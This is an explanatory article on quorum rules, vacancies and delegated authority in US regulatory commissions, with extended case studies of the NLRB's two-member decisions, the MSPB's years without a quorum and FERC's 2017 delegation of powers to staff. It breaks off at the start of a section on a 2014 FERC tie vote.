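# Quorum, vacancies and delegated authority in technology oversight bodies

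## How a commission acts and how it loses the power to act

A regulatory commission is a government agency that several people head jointly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks in the United States, has five seats, as do the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The members jointly exercise the agency's legal powers by voting. A vote counts only if a minimum number of members, called a quorum, take part. A commission without a quorum keeps its budget, staff and statute, but it generally cannot issue rules, bring enforcement cases or decide disputes until new members fill the empty seats.

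Most federal agencies have a single head rather than a commission, which makes it clear who is responsible, and the president can usually dismiss that person at will. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026), a study in the Stanford Law Review, traces the multimember form to the Progressive Era, the reform period around 1900. Members of Congress then believed that several experts debating a matter, at some distance from party politics, would decide it better than one appointee. They also hoped the public would accept the result, and senators reporting on the planned FTC in 1914 expected a board's decisions to be "more readily accepted as impartial and well considered". Commissioners' terms often outlast a four-year presidency, so appointees of different presidents serve together.

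### The working rules

The FCC's statute sets a quorum of three members but has no voting rule, which would specify how many votes carry a motion. A federal appeals court held in 1958 that a majority of the members present is enough, so two votes can bind the five-seat commission if only three members attend. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works the same way. The three-seat National Indian Gaming Commission needs two votes for its main decisions regardless of how many members attend, so each of those decisions has the support of a majority of the full commission.

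A commission deadlocks when it has a quorum but cannot decide, either because the vote is tied or because no outcome has enough votes. The Federal Election Commission can easily deadlock because it has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party (FEC, *Commissioners*). This kind of legal cap is called a party-balance rule. At the FCC, the cap is three of five seats, which allows one party to hold a majority while the other is still represented.

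Other rules govern how long members stay. A holdover is a member who stays after their term ends, until they are replaced or a time limit expires. FCC members may hold over until the end of the next session of Congress. Removal protection limits the grounds on which the president may dismiss a member, typically to neglect of duty or malfeasance. The FCC's statute has no such clause. Bednar (2018) compared 24 independent commissions in *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions* and found eight with party balance but no removal protection. He found this combination odd because a president could dismiss an opposition member who followed the party line too closely and appoint a more moderate one from the same party.

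Commissions also act through delegated authority, which is power that the law gives to the commission and the commission passes to staff or to a single member. The FCC may delegate most of its functions by a published rule or order if a majority of the members then in office agree. The SEC may not delegate general rulemaking or changes to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision.

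Some delegations matter most after members leave. Sub-quorum authority means the powers that remaining members or staff may still use when a body lacks a quorum. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews government surveillance, adopted rules for sub-quorum authority in October 2024. In April 2026, with only one member left, the board was relying on those rules and still publishing staff reports, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

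When a commission stalls, the default on inaction (what happens to an application the regulator does not decide) determines who suffers. Some schemes treat the application as approved once a deadline passes, while others keep the applicant barred. If a commission acts while its authority is in doubt, a properly constituted commission can later ratify the decision by voting to adopt it.

A commission with a quorum and enough votes may still not reach a decision. In many commissions, the chair controls the agenda and directs the staff. Phillips argues in *Commission Chairs* that a majority cannot enact a policy if the chair forbids staff to draft it or refuses to hold the vote.

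### What a quorum trades off

If three members of a five-member commission favour option A and two favour option B, A wins when everyone attends. If two of A's supporters are absent, B wins by two votes to one, even though most of the commission favours A. An ordinary majority quorum makes this outcome rarer but does not prevent it, since three of the five members are present. Requiring three votes in favour would prevent it. Bednar and Phillips reply that A's supporters can attend when they know the outcome depends on them. That addresses absences but not vacancies, because a vacant seat has no member who could attend.

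A thinly attended commission may also deliberate one-sidedly, even if the full membership would have voted the same way. The Access Board, which writes accessibility standards, has 25 seats, and the law reserves seven for people with disabilities. If those seven members are missing, the board deliberates without the experience Congress wanted them to bring.

Requiring everyone to attend would remove both dangers but create a third, because a single illness could stop the commission from acting. The larger the body, the more likely it is that somebody is away. Members could also stay away on purpose. In the five-member example, the two supporters of B could block A indefinitely this way. The usual compromise is to require a simple majority of members to attend, which makes a minority decision unlikely and leaves room for a few absences.

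The effect of vacancies on a majority quorum depends on which seats are counted. A fixed-number quorum is a majority of all the seats the law creates, including empty ones. A members-in-office quorum is a majority of only the filled seats, so it shrinks as members leave. If a nine-seat body has two vacancies, the fixed-number rule still requires five members to attend. The members-in-office rule requires four of the remaining seven, and that number drops by one for every two further departures.

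| Members in office, of nine seats | Fixed-number quorum | Members-in-office quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | cannot act | 3 |
| 1 | cannot act | 1 |

If a commission designed for nine members has five in office and bases its quorum on members in office, three can meet and two can carry a motion. In the last row of the table, a single person heads the commission, a form the legislature declined to create. The fixed-number rule prevents this and gives whoever appoints members a reason to fill the seats, but it also leaves four willing members unable to act.

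### Who sets the quorum

When a statute does not set quorum or voting rules, judges can use the common law, which courts have built up case by case, here mostly from disputes over town councils and company boards. Under the common law, a simple majority of the members is a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a motion. Legal treatises disagree on whether vacant seats count toward the total membership when calculating a quorum. They do in company law, but company directors can usually fill a vacancy themselves, and federal commissioners cannot. The common law also forbids a body to change its own quorum without express permission, a principle a Maryland court applied to Baltimore's city council in 1886.

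Federal courts have not held commissions to that last principle. In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC was justified in following the common law and letting a majority of a quorum decide. The FTC's statute sets no quorum, and the commission had been using its own three-member rule since 1915. The Court did not rule on the agency's power to write that rule because nobody in the case had challenged it.

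The SEC's statute does not set a quorum. The SEC's own rule sets it at three members, or at the number in office if that is fewer than three. In *Falcon Trading Group v. SEC* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington found sufficient authority for this rule in the SEC's general power to make necessary or appropriate rules. It held that an agency with such a power "may create its own quorum rule" unless a statute prevents it. An agency cannot override a quorum set by statute, as the Supreme Court confirmed for the National Labor Relations Board in *New Process Steel* (2010).

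Under *Falcon Trading*, a commission that is losing members has considerable latitude to keep acting. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's statute sets no quorum, and its bylaws make a sole remaining director a quorum. Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies* (2026), an opinion article by Bednar and Phillips, lists three agencies that were still acting that February with most of their seats empty: the FTC with two of five members, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission with one of five, and the National Credit Union Administration with one of three. The credit union regulator was acting even though its own regulations require two members to agree on any action. Bednar and Phillips think the appeals courts erred and want litigants to say so, which may affect how they interpret the data.

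### What Congress writes and what commissions write

The data are the fullest available. Bednar and Phillips began with a standard sourcebook of federal agencies, added commissions from other research, and dropped bodies made up mainly of state governors and cabinet secretaries, which are unlikely to run short of members, leaving 76 commissions. They coded each commission's statute and its own procedural rules separately, and wrote to agencies for rules they could not find in print. Only 20 of the 76 are regulators in the ordinary sense. Eight decide disputes involving other agencies, and 48, including Amtrak and several scholarship foundations, mainly provide services.

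Congress wrote a quorum rule into the statutes of 41 commissions. The quorum is a fixed number in 28 of them and a majority of members in office in four. Eight statutes require "a majority" without specifying of what, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's has its own formula, which temporarily allows two members to form a quorum. The 20 regulators are similar to the other commissions. Ten have a statutory quorum, and seven of those quorums are fixed numbers. *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal*, a blog post by Bednar and Phillips about the project, mistakenly gives the fixed-number share of statutory rules as 89.3 per cent. The correct share is 68.3 per cent, and the higher figure is the proportion of fixed-number statutes that require a simple majority.

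The other 35 statutes have no quorum rule, which left the commissions to set their own. Nine chose a majority of members in office, six a fixed number, six an unspecified majority, and two a members-in-office rule with a minimum number. Bednar and Phillips found no rule for the remaining twelve.

Bednar and Phillips conclude from this contrast that Congress favours deliberation, though they call this preference weak, and that commissions favour rules that keep them working. The numbers alone are weaker support than they look, because a commission can choose its quorum only where Congress was silent. Congress may have been silent where it cared less, so the two groups of agencies may differ to begin with. The commissions' explanations for changing their rules are better evidence. The Federal Reserve Board loosened its quorum in 2017 because vacancies had made routine business difficult. The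 FTC had done so in 2005, after its chair's repeated recusals (withdrawals from particular cases) put its three-member quorum at risk.

To preserve continuity, Congress usually tries to keep commission seats occupied and seldom lets a depleted body carry on. It wrote holdover provisions for 58 of the 76 commissions, 25 of them with a time limit, and removal protection for 27. Party-balance rules cover 46. Twelve commissions have an express rule for acting without a quorum when seats are vacant, but Congress wrote only three of those rules.

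### How the seats empty

A recusal can leave a commission without a quorum, but only for the case from which the member is recused. Longer losses of a quorum come from vacancies, which arise in four ways.

A commission can lose its quorum when members' terms expire. On 20 January 2025, the terms of three of the Export-Import Bank's four serving directors ended, and the bank lost its quorum that day. A holdover clause, which lets members serve past the end of their terms, helps only if they are willing to stay.

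Members resign, often because the other party has won the presidency. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission went from five members to one in 2025. Bednar and Phillips say in a footnote that the commission's rules would allow one member to act, but the regulation they cite is the SEC's. Members can also resign as a tactic. During the first Trump administration, there were rumours that the FCC's only Democrat would leave to stall the repeal of the agency's net-neutrality rules.

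A president can deprive a commission of its quorum by removing members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed two of the four remaining members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, leaving it one short of the three it needs to act. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court took up whether removal protections can prevent a president from removing commissioners.

Finally, a commission can lose its quorum because appointments are slow. Presidents take longer to nominate commissioners than to nominate the heads of agencies led by one person, and commissioners' nominations fail more often in the Senate. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases. Employees who tried to go to court instead were unsuccessful, because the appeals court responsible regarded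 the missing quorum as a "temporary circumstance". The board lost its quorum again in March 2025 because the president removed one member and another retired at the end of his term, though the law would have let him stay another year.

When the head of an ordinary agency leaves, the president can name an acting official under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act. That act excludes the members of most multimember bodies. The main exception is for ex officio members, who sit on a board because they hold another post. Whoever is acting in that post can take the seat. Unusually, the Export-Import Bank announced in February 2025 that acting appointments had restored its quorum. The Constitution also allows temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess, but the Senate has permitted none since 2012.

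### The 2025 count

Bednar and Phillips list fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and 7 October 2025. Three had lacked one since before 2025, including an insurance-licensing body that has never had any members. Removals were the immediate cause in eight cases, resignations in three and expired terms in three. Four of the fifteen are also on Bednar and Phillips's list of twelve major commissions: the FCC, the Federal Election Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

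The FCC should not be included, because it lacked a quorum for only seventeen days, well short of the study's one-month threshold. Bednar and Phillips date the loss to 6 June 2025 and give no end date, which in their notation means that the quorum was still missing in October. The start date is right, since two commissioners left that day and two remained, as the law firm Cooley had anticipated in *FCC About to Have Only Two Commissioners (Less Than a Quorum)* (2025). But the Senate confirmed a third, Olivia Trusty, by 53 votes to 45 on 17 June, according to Axios' *Senate confirms Trusty as FCC commissioner* (2025). She took the oath on 23 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trusty Sworn In As FCC Commissioner* (2025), and three days later voted on three items at the monthly meeting, according to its *Trusty Makes FCC Debut At Open Meeting* (2025). The FCC's own records also support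 this timing. In *Statement of The Honorable Olivia Trusty* (2025), Trusty told a Senate committee on 17 December that she had joined nearly six months earlier.

The privacy board (PCLOB) appears to be missing from the same list. It is in the sample of 76, with a statutory quorum of three, and its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that it had no quorum as of September. Replacing the FCC with the privacy board leaves the total at fifteen, with three major commissions instead of four. The errors do not affect the coding of statutes and procedural rules, which the appendix documents citation by citation.

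## The National Labor Relations Board: decisions made without a quorum

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles disputes between private employers, their workers and unions in the United States. It rules on unfair labour practices, such as dismissing someone for organising a union, and runs the elections in which employees vote on whether a union will represent them. The board has five seats, and its statute sets the quorum at three. The SEC's members had loosened their own quorum rule, but the NLRB's members could not change a rule set by statute. When they expected to fall to two members at the end of 2007, they used their power to delegate instead.

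### Three members for three days

Congress set up the board in 1935 with three seats and a quorum of two. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act enlarged it to five seats and raised the quorum to three. To speed up the board's work, the act also let it delegate any or all of its powers to a group of at least three members, with a group quorum of two. Under another clause, a vacancy does not impair the remaining members' right to exercise the board's powers.

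In December 2007 the board had four members, two of whom held temporary appointments that would end with the year. On 20 December the four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three: Wilma Liebman, a Democrat; Peter Schaumber, a Republican; and Peter Kirsanow, one of the two temporary appointees. The delegation took effect on 28 December, and Kirsanow's appointment expired on 31 December. From then on Liebman and Schaumber acted as a two-member quorum of the three-member group.

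The board's minutes record that the members planned this from the start. They relied on a 2003 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises federal agencies on the law. At the same meeting, they gave the board's general counsel standing authority to conduct litigation that would normally need their approval case by case.

The arrangement lasted 27 months, until President Obama made two temporary appointments in March 2010. During that time, Liebman and Schaumber decided almost 600 cases. They ruled only where they agreed and held the other cases for future members, according to a board press release that the law firm Vorys reproduced in *NLRB Announces Plan for Remanded Cases* (2010). Every decision therefore had support from both political parties, though only two of the board's five seats were filled.

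### The argument over one section

New Process Steel ran a plant in Butler, Indiana, where it had stopped recognising the machinists' union. According to an NLRB press release (2010), Liebman and Schaumber ordered the company to recognise the union, honour a contract negotiated in 2007 and repay the workers' lost income. The company went to court, arguing that two members had no authority to issue the order.

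Five of the six federal appeals courts that considered the 2007 delegation accepted it, though not always for the same reasons. The Seventh Circuit, which heard New Process Steel's case, reasoned that the board had lawfully delegated its powers while it still had enough members, and that two members were a quorum of the group that received those powers. The Ninth Circuit had upheld a similar two-member decision in 1982 by comparing the group to a panel of three appeal judges, two of whom may finish a case if the third dies. The sixth court, the D.C. Circuit in Washington, disagreed, holding in *Laurel Baye* (2009) that a group's delegated power lapses once the board itself has fewer than three members.

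The Supreme Court ruled against the board by five votes to four in *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2010). Nobody disputed that the group was lawful during its first three days, or that two of its members could have decided a case then if the third was recused. The justices divided over the phrase "group of three or more members". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, read it as requiring the group to keep three members for as long as it used the board's powers. The government argued that the group needed three members only when the board delegated those powers. Stevens called this reading "textually permissible in a narrow sense" but objected that it would allow a third member to join for one minute before a term expired, after which two people could run the board indefinitely despite its three-member quorum requirement.

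Stevens also reasoned that Congress could have kept the original quorum of two if it had wanted two members to run the board. In his view, the board's own practice also counted against it, because it had previously replaced members who left a group and had issued no decisions during two earlier periods with only two members, in 1993–94 and 2001–02. The government could not rely on two members being a quorum of the group, Stevens wrote, because a quorum is the number who must take part in a decision, and having that number does not prove that the group itself is properly constituted.

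Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had rewritten the section. He argued that Congress had made two members a quorum of any group without distinguishing between absences caused by illness, recusal or vacancy, and that the vacancy clause expressly protected the remaining members. He added that before 1947 two members had issued nearly 500 decisions while the third seat was empty. He thought the board's habit of refilling its groups showed only that it preferred three members when it had them.

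The pre-1947 history supports Kennedy less than it first appears to, because the board's quorum was then two. His point about recusal is harder to answer, since Congress plainly did not consider a third vote essential in every case. But unlike a recusal, which affects one case, this vacancy affected every case for more than two years. Kennedy conceded that Congress probably did not expect that, but thought it even less likely that Congress meant the board to close. Stevens replied that Congress could easily authorise a two-member board if it wanted one, but it has kept the quorum at three.

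### Deciding again and ratifying

When the Court ruled, 96 of the two-member decisions were before the federal courts, including six at the Supreme Court. The board asked the courts to return them all and planned to assign each to a panel of Liebman, Schaumber and one other member. The first four panels affirmed the original results without dissent (Cary, 2010, *NLRB Issues First Decisions in Remanded Cases*). These results are weak evidence of what a full board would have decided originally, because two of the three members on each panel had already ruled on the case.

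The board had issued new decisions in all the returned cases by March 2013, according to *Practical Implications of Noel Canning on the National Labor Relations Board* (2014), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. The board closed nearly all the others without further review, so new decisions covered only about a fifth of the two-member cases. Some observers suggested that most employers saw no point in paying to get the same result again.

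The board ratified its hiring, purchasing and administrative actions from the same 27 months all at once instead of reconsidering each one. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that anyone had challenged this. Courts have sometimes accepted ratification of enforcement decisions. In *Federal Election Commission v. Legi-Tech* (1996), the D.C. Circuit let a reconstituted commission adopt its earlier decision to pursue a case. The court reasoned that, "given human nature", starting again would not produce a more detached judgment.

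### Members whose appointments were invalid

In 2011 the board was again about to lose its quorum, because one of its three members was due to leave at the end of the Senate's session. The Senate did not act on President Obama's nominees. Over the winter break, it met every three or four days for brief sessions at which it planned to do no business. Obama treated the Senate as being in recess and appointed three members without its consent on 4 January 2012.

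A month later the board ruled against Noel Canning, a Pepsi bottler that had failed to put an agreement with the Teamsters union in writing. The company argued that the three appointments were invalid and that the board therefore had no quorum. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) all nine justices agreed that the appointments were invalid. A majority held that a three-day break was too short to count as a recess for this purpose.

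The board plainly had only two members in 2008, but in 2012 it appeared to have all five, and the legal defect was not certain until two and a half years later. By then the board had issued about 700 decisions over 19 months.

The Board responded much as it had in 2010. It set aside its orders in 43 cases that were before the appeals courts and asked the courts to return others. It finished reconsidering the returned cases on 26 June 2015, a year after the ruling, having issued 103 new decisions, according to the NLRB's *Information on Decisions Issued by January 4, 2012 Board Member Appointees*.

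The invalid board had also appointed staff, including three of the regional directors who run the NLRB's local offices. A further NLRB notice describes how the agency repaired those appointments. On 18 July 2014 a properly constituted board ratified the board's administrative acts from the invalid period and expressly authorised the three directors' selection. On 30 July the directors ratified everything they had done in office, including their actions in election cases. The board had to act first because the directors needed valid appointments before they could ratify their own earlier acts. The Third Circuit accepted this two-step ratification in *Advanced Disposal Services East v. NLRB* (2016).

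### Staff who kept their powers

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in *Laurel Baye*, delegated power lapses whenever the board lacks a quorum. That would stop the work of the regional directors and the general counsel as well as the two-member decisions. In footnote 4 of *New Process Steel*, the majority declined to adopt this reasoning. Stevens wrote that the three-member group had ended because it no longer had three members, and that this did not "cast doubt on the prior delegations of authority to nongroup members". But he called the staff's powers a separate question that the Court was not deciding. Kennedy thought the assurance "cold comfort", since the majority had not rejected the D.C. Circuit's view outright.

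The D.C. Circuit decided two cases on this question on the same day. In *UC Health v. National Labor Relations Board* (2015), security officers at a Cincinnati hospital had voted narrowly for a union in April 2013, when the board had no valid quorum. The regional director certified the result under a 1961 delegation from the board. The hospital refused to bargain, arguing that a director could not use the board's powers when the board itself could not.

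The court upheld the election by two votes to one. It found that Congress had applied the quorum rule to the board but had not addressed what happens to existing delegations when the board loses its quorum. At the time, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the court found the board's reading reasonable. It distinguished *Laurel Baye* because the two members in that case had used the board's final authority, whereas the board can review anything a regional director does. Undisputed elections could go ahead without a quorum, and any objections could wait until the board had new members.

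The companion case was *SSC Mystic Operating Company, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2015), in which nurses at a Connecticut nursing home had voted 64 to 40 for a union. The employer also challenged the regional director's authority because the agency had extended his region from Connecticut to Massachusetts in 2012, while the board lacked a quorum. The court did not decide whether the extension was valid, because the director had held authority over Connecticut since a valid appointment in 2010. Appointments and delegations made after a board loses its quorum therefore remain much more open to challenge than those made before.

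Judge David Sentelle, who had written *Laurel Baye*, dissented in *SSC Mystic*. He thought the *Laurel Baye* rule applied to regional directors as well as to groups of members. When SSC Mystic (2016) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, it pointed out that the justices had not deferred to the board when they interpreted the same section in *New Process Steel*. The board answered that the section's text and structure had ruled out its earlier reading, so deference did not arise. That answer is hard to reconcile with Stevens's concession that the text permitted the reading. In its reply, the company cited Sentelle and Judge Laurence Silberman's dissent in *UC Health*.

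The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2016. By then the Fourth Circuit, in *Bluefield Hospital* (2016), and the Third Circuit, in *Advanced Disposal*, had also upheld the directors' authority. In *Hospital of Barstow, Inc. v. NLRB* (2018), the D.C. Circuit extended that authority to elections in which the parties had agreed to let the director settle disputes without board review. The ruling weakens the finality argument on which *UC Health* rested. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission later relied on these cases to support its own staff's authority.

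### The board that stopped

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, did not try to decide cases without a quorum. It has three seats and needs two members for a quorum. Mark Robbins was the only member left after January 2017, and all three seats were empty after February 2019. Robbins kept reading files and recording votes in case a colleague arrived, but none came in time for those votes to count. He could not do what the labour board had done, because that required two members and a statute that made two a quorum of a group.

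Administrative judges on the board's staff continued to hear appeals and issue initial decisions. If neither side asked the board to review a decision, it became final and the employee could take it to the appeals court. A petition for review from either side stopped the case, so an agency that had lost before the judge could prevent a final ruling by petitioning a board that could not act. Petitions from both employees and agencies joined the backlog of about 3,800 cases.

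Employees could not avoid the queue by suing first, because the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 requires most federal employees who contest a dismissal to go to the board before any court. This requirement, called exhaustion of remedies, usually saves judges from deciding disputes that an agency could settle, but it depends on the agency being able to settle them. The appeals court treated the missing quorum as temporary, but it lasted more than five years. The delay favoured the employer throughout, because employees who had lost before the judge stayed dismissed.

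On these figures, acting without a quorum did less damage than stopping. The labour board decided almost 600 cases and had to redo about a hundred. But the comparison is rough, because the labour board's gap was less than half as long and its two members decided only the cases on which they agreed.

### Both boards since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the NLRB, which left two members. The chairman's term expired in August, leaving David Prouty, a Democrat, as the only member, according to the law firm Taft's *Agency Update*. The Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum* counts 345 days without a quorum, although court orders put Wilcox back in office for a few weeks in the spring. Regional directors kept running elections, but if an employer lost an election and refused to bargain, the board had too few members to order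 it to.

Two new Republican members took office on 7 January 2026. The board's first published decision, *Satellite Healthcare*, came eight days later and is described in *The Board Is Back* (2026), by the law firm Proskauer. The employer argued that *UC Health* was no longer valid precedent because the Supreme Court had abandoned *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). The board rejected this argument because the Court had expressly preserved the results of earlier *Chevron* cases. That protects the existing rulings, but an appeals court that has not yet ruled on the section could interpret it afresh. The employer can still appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Regional Directors' Power When Board Lacks Quorum*.

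The board nearly lost its quorum again in August 2026. Prouty's term was due to end on 27 August, and the labour statute has no provision for members to stay on after their terms end. The Senate confirmed Prouty for a second term on 7 August, just before a five-week recess, and added a third Republican, James Macy, by 51 votes to 47, as Labor Relations Update (2026) reported. By custom the board overturns its own precedents only with three votes in favour, and it had kept to this while it had two Republicans and one Democrat, according to Frantz Ward's *With Recent NLRB Confirmations, the Table Is Set for Reconsideration* (2026). Macy's arrival gave the Republicans those three votes. One seat remained vacant after the August confirmations, and the next term expires in December 2027.

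The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum again in March 2025 and regained it that October, when the Senate confirmed James Woodruff. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, completed four rules that move several kinds of appeal from the board to itself (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). The Supreme Court's June ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* also allows the president to dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause. In September Liz Oyer, dismissed by the Justice Department as pardon attorney in 2025, called the board "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*).

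## The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission: giving powers to staff before the quorum is lost

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity prices in the United States, licenses hydroelectric dams and decides whether companies may build interstate gas pipelines. It has five seats, and its statute sets the quorum at three. In 2017 its members knew when they would lose their quorum and delegated powers beforehand, as the labour board's members had done ten years earlier. FERC's members gave those powers to staff rather than to a group of members, and left the most contentious decisions to a future commission.

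Two Republican commissioners left in 2015 and 2016, and President Obama nominated nobody to replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017). The three remaining commissioners were all Democrats. On 25 January 2017 President Trump made one of them, Cheryl LaFleur, acting chair in place of Norman Bay, and Bay resigned effective 3 February.

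### What happens when FERC does nothing

A utility that wants to change its wholesale electricity rates must normally file the change with FERC 60 days before it takes effect. If FERC issues no order in that time, the change takes effect "by operation of law". A gas pipeline, like a nuclear reactor, needs approval before construction can start, in this case a certificate from FERC. If FERC lost its quorum, rate increases would therefore take effect without a commission order, and new pipelines would have to wait.

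FERC normally votes on a rate filing before the 60 days run out. Under the Federal Power Act (Title 16 of the U.S. Code), it can suspend a new rate for up to five months while it holds a hearing, where the utility must prove that any increase is reasonable. If the hearing takes longer, the utility may start charging the new rate, but FERC can make it refund, with interest, any part of an increase that proves unjustified.

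Customers get these protections only if FERC issues an order. Under the law in 2017, opponents also could not appeal a rate that took effect without an order. FERC rarely let rates take effect this way. In *Testimony of James Danly* (2017), the commission's general counsel told a Senate subcommittee that he knew of only six cases, counting both electricity and gas.

### The order of 3 February 2017

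On Bay's last day, the three commissioners issued FERC's *Order Delegating Further Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017) to stop rate filings from taking effect by default while the commission lacked a quorum. If a filing's deadline fell during that time, the director of FERC's Office of Energy Market Regulation could suspend the new rate and then let it take effect subject to refund. The director could leave the final decision to a later commission or send the dispute to a hearing and a settlement judge.

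FERC has no power to suspend a rate cut or a utility's first rate, or to make either subject to refund. For these filings, the order let staff open a proceeding under section 206 of the act, which covers rates already in force.

The director could also accept uncontested settlements and rule on uncontested requests to waive the terms of a tariff, the public document that sets out a company's rates and conditions. Staff could extend deadlines where a statute allowed it, such as the 180-day limit on reviewing a merger. All earlier delegations to staff continued. The commissioners added that inspections of dams and gas terminals could continue even without the order, by analogy with the law that lets agencies protect life and property when their funding lapses.

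Staff could not give final approval to disputed rates, accept contested settlements or issue new rules. They also could not make final decisions on major pipelines, gas terminals, hydroelectric projects or many utility mergers. They could finish the environmental reviews for these projects and draft orders for future commissioners to vote on.

The commissioners also kept the power to rule on requests for rehearing, in which a party asks the commission to reconsider a decision. A party must make this request before going to court. FERC's secretary could already extend the time for answering these requests, so anyone who objected to a staff decision might have to wait for a quorum before a judge would hear the case.

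The new powers took effect on 4 February and would end 14 days after the quorum returned, or earlier if a commission with a quorum withdrew them. This limit kept staff from holding the powers indefinitely but gave new commissioners two weeks to take over pending filings.

### The legal basis

The commissioners relied mainly on their statutory power to make procedural and administrative rules. They also cited FERC's existing delegations and the four appeals court rulings that had let labour board staff keep working without a quorum. They issued the order without the usual public notice, saying there was no time for it.

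The labour board rulings only partly support the order. In both agencies, the members delegated the powers while they had a quorum, and they or their successors could review what staff did. But the labour board's regional directors had held their election powers since 1961, under a clause that expressly allows this delegation. FERC's commissioners gave staff new powers on their last day with a quorum and cited no comparable clause. In that respect, their order resembled the labour board's failed 2007 delegation, though FERC's statute lacks the wording about a "group" that the ruling against that delegation relied on.

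JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff* (2017), a legal commentary, found little risk in staff scheduling conferences, extending deadlines or opening hearings, because these steps do not resolve anything. It raised doubts about staff making substantive decisions, but the commissioners had limited that risk by making disputed rates provisional and by letting staff decide settlements and waivers only when nobody objected.

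They also had a precedent from 1993, when FERC delegated authority to its secretary and several office directors in what the 2017 order calls similar circumstances.

### One rate filing, three outcomes

Suppose a utility collects $10 million a month from its wholesale customers and files on 1 March to collect $12 million. The 60 days end on 30 April. Suppose also that $11 million is the reasonable figure, and that FERC needs until the following May to determine that.

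With a quorum, FERC can reject the increase, accept it or suspend it. If it suspends the increase for the full five months, customers pay $10 million a month from May to September and $12 million from October to April. If FERC then decides on $11 million, the utility refunds $1 million for each of the seven months at the higher rate, plus interest. Customers could have asked for a rehearing and then gone to court if FERC had accepted the $12 million outright.

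If FERC has no quorum but staff hold the delegated power, they can suspend the rate briefly and then let it take effect subject to refund. Customers pay $12 million a month from May. They wait longer for their money, but a later commission can order the utility to refund the extra $12 million collected over the year. Staff cannot set the $11 million figure, so customers can get the refund only if a quorum returns.

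If nobody acts, customers also pay $12 million a month from May, but with no refund condition. They can file a complaint under section 206, but they have to prove the rate is unreasonable, and any refund can start no earlier than the date of the complaint. If they complain on 1 September, they cannot recover the $4 million they overpaid from May to August, even if they win.

The delegation mattered most for contested rate increases. Staff could not decide these cases, but they could preserve the refunds that customers would have lost if the agency had not acted.

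### Before and after the deadline

FERC approved three large pipelines on 2 and 3 February: Rover, Atlantic Sunrise and Northern Access. ENR's *In Last-Minute Rush, FERC Approves 3 Pipelines* put their combined cost at more than $7.6 billion. Their combined capacity was about 5.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, based on the figures in Argus Media's *US pipeline developers could face new delays* (2017). According to the US Energy Information Administration's *FERC certificates several new natural gas pipelines in 2017* (2017), FERC approved seven projects in the first five weeks of 2017, with a combined capacity of more than 7 billion cubic feet a day, compared with 17.6 billion in all of 2016.

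Argus Media had reported a week earlier that FERC was close to finishing work on all three pipelines, so the deadline probably led FERC to vote sooner without skipping its reviews. A fourth project at the same stage, Nexus, missed the deadline. Requests for rehearing from opponents of the approved pipelines had to wait for a quorum, even though Rover's developers planned to start building within weeks.

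The last-minute decisions covered more than pipelines, and some went against the applicant. On 2 February the commission rejected a Midwestern grid operator's plan for a separate capacity auction, according to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Electricity Committee* (2018).

Over the next six months, staff issued 200 orders under the new powers, 68 of them subject to further commission order, according to FERC (2017). They also continued to decide matters under the older delegations. In May they held a two-day conference on how state energy policies affect the eastern electricity markets. More than eighty parties sent comments afterwards, but only commissioners could use this evidence to set policy.

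By the summer, LaFleur was the only commissioner left. The staff kept the same powers, because the order did not depend on how many members remained.

The law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report (2017) described rulemakings and contested proceedings as "essentially stalled". In late February, 33 pipeline projects had applications before FERC and another 20 had begun the preliminary process. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *The $50 Billion Backlog Of U.S. Energy Projects* (2017) estimated the backlog at $50 billion by August. That figure is the value of the projects, not the cost of the delay, and some would not have been ready for a vote before August anyway.

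The quorum returned on 10 August, when Robert Powelson took the oath and joined LaFleur and Neil Chatterjee. The delegation ended two weeks later, on 23 August according to FERC and 24 August according to the Energy Bar Association. According to FERC's *News Release* (2017), the commissioners planned to start voting in writing immediately, before their first public meeting on 20 September. Even so, the five northeastern pipelines they approved in October were among the first approved since February, according to EIA (2017).

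### A tie in New England

A rate can also take effect by default when FERC has a quorum but its members are evenly divided. This happened in September 2014, after an auction held by ISO New England, the non-profit company that runs the region's electricity markets.

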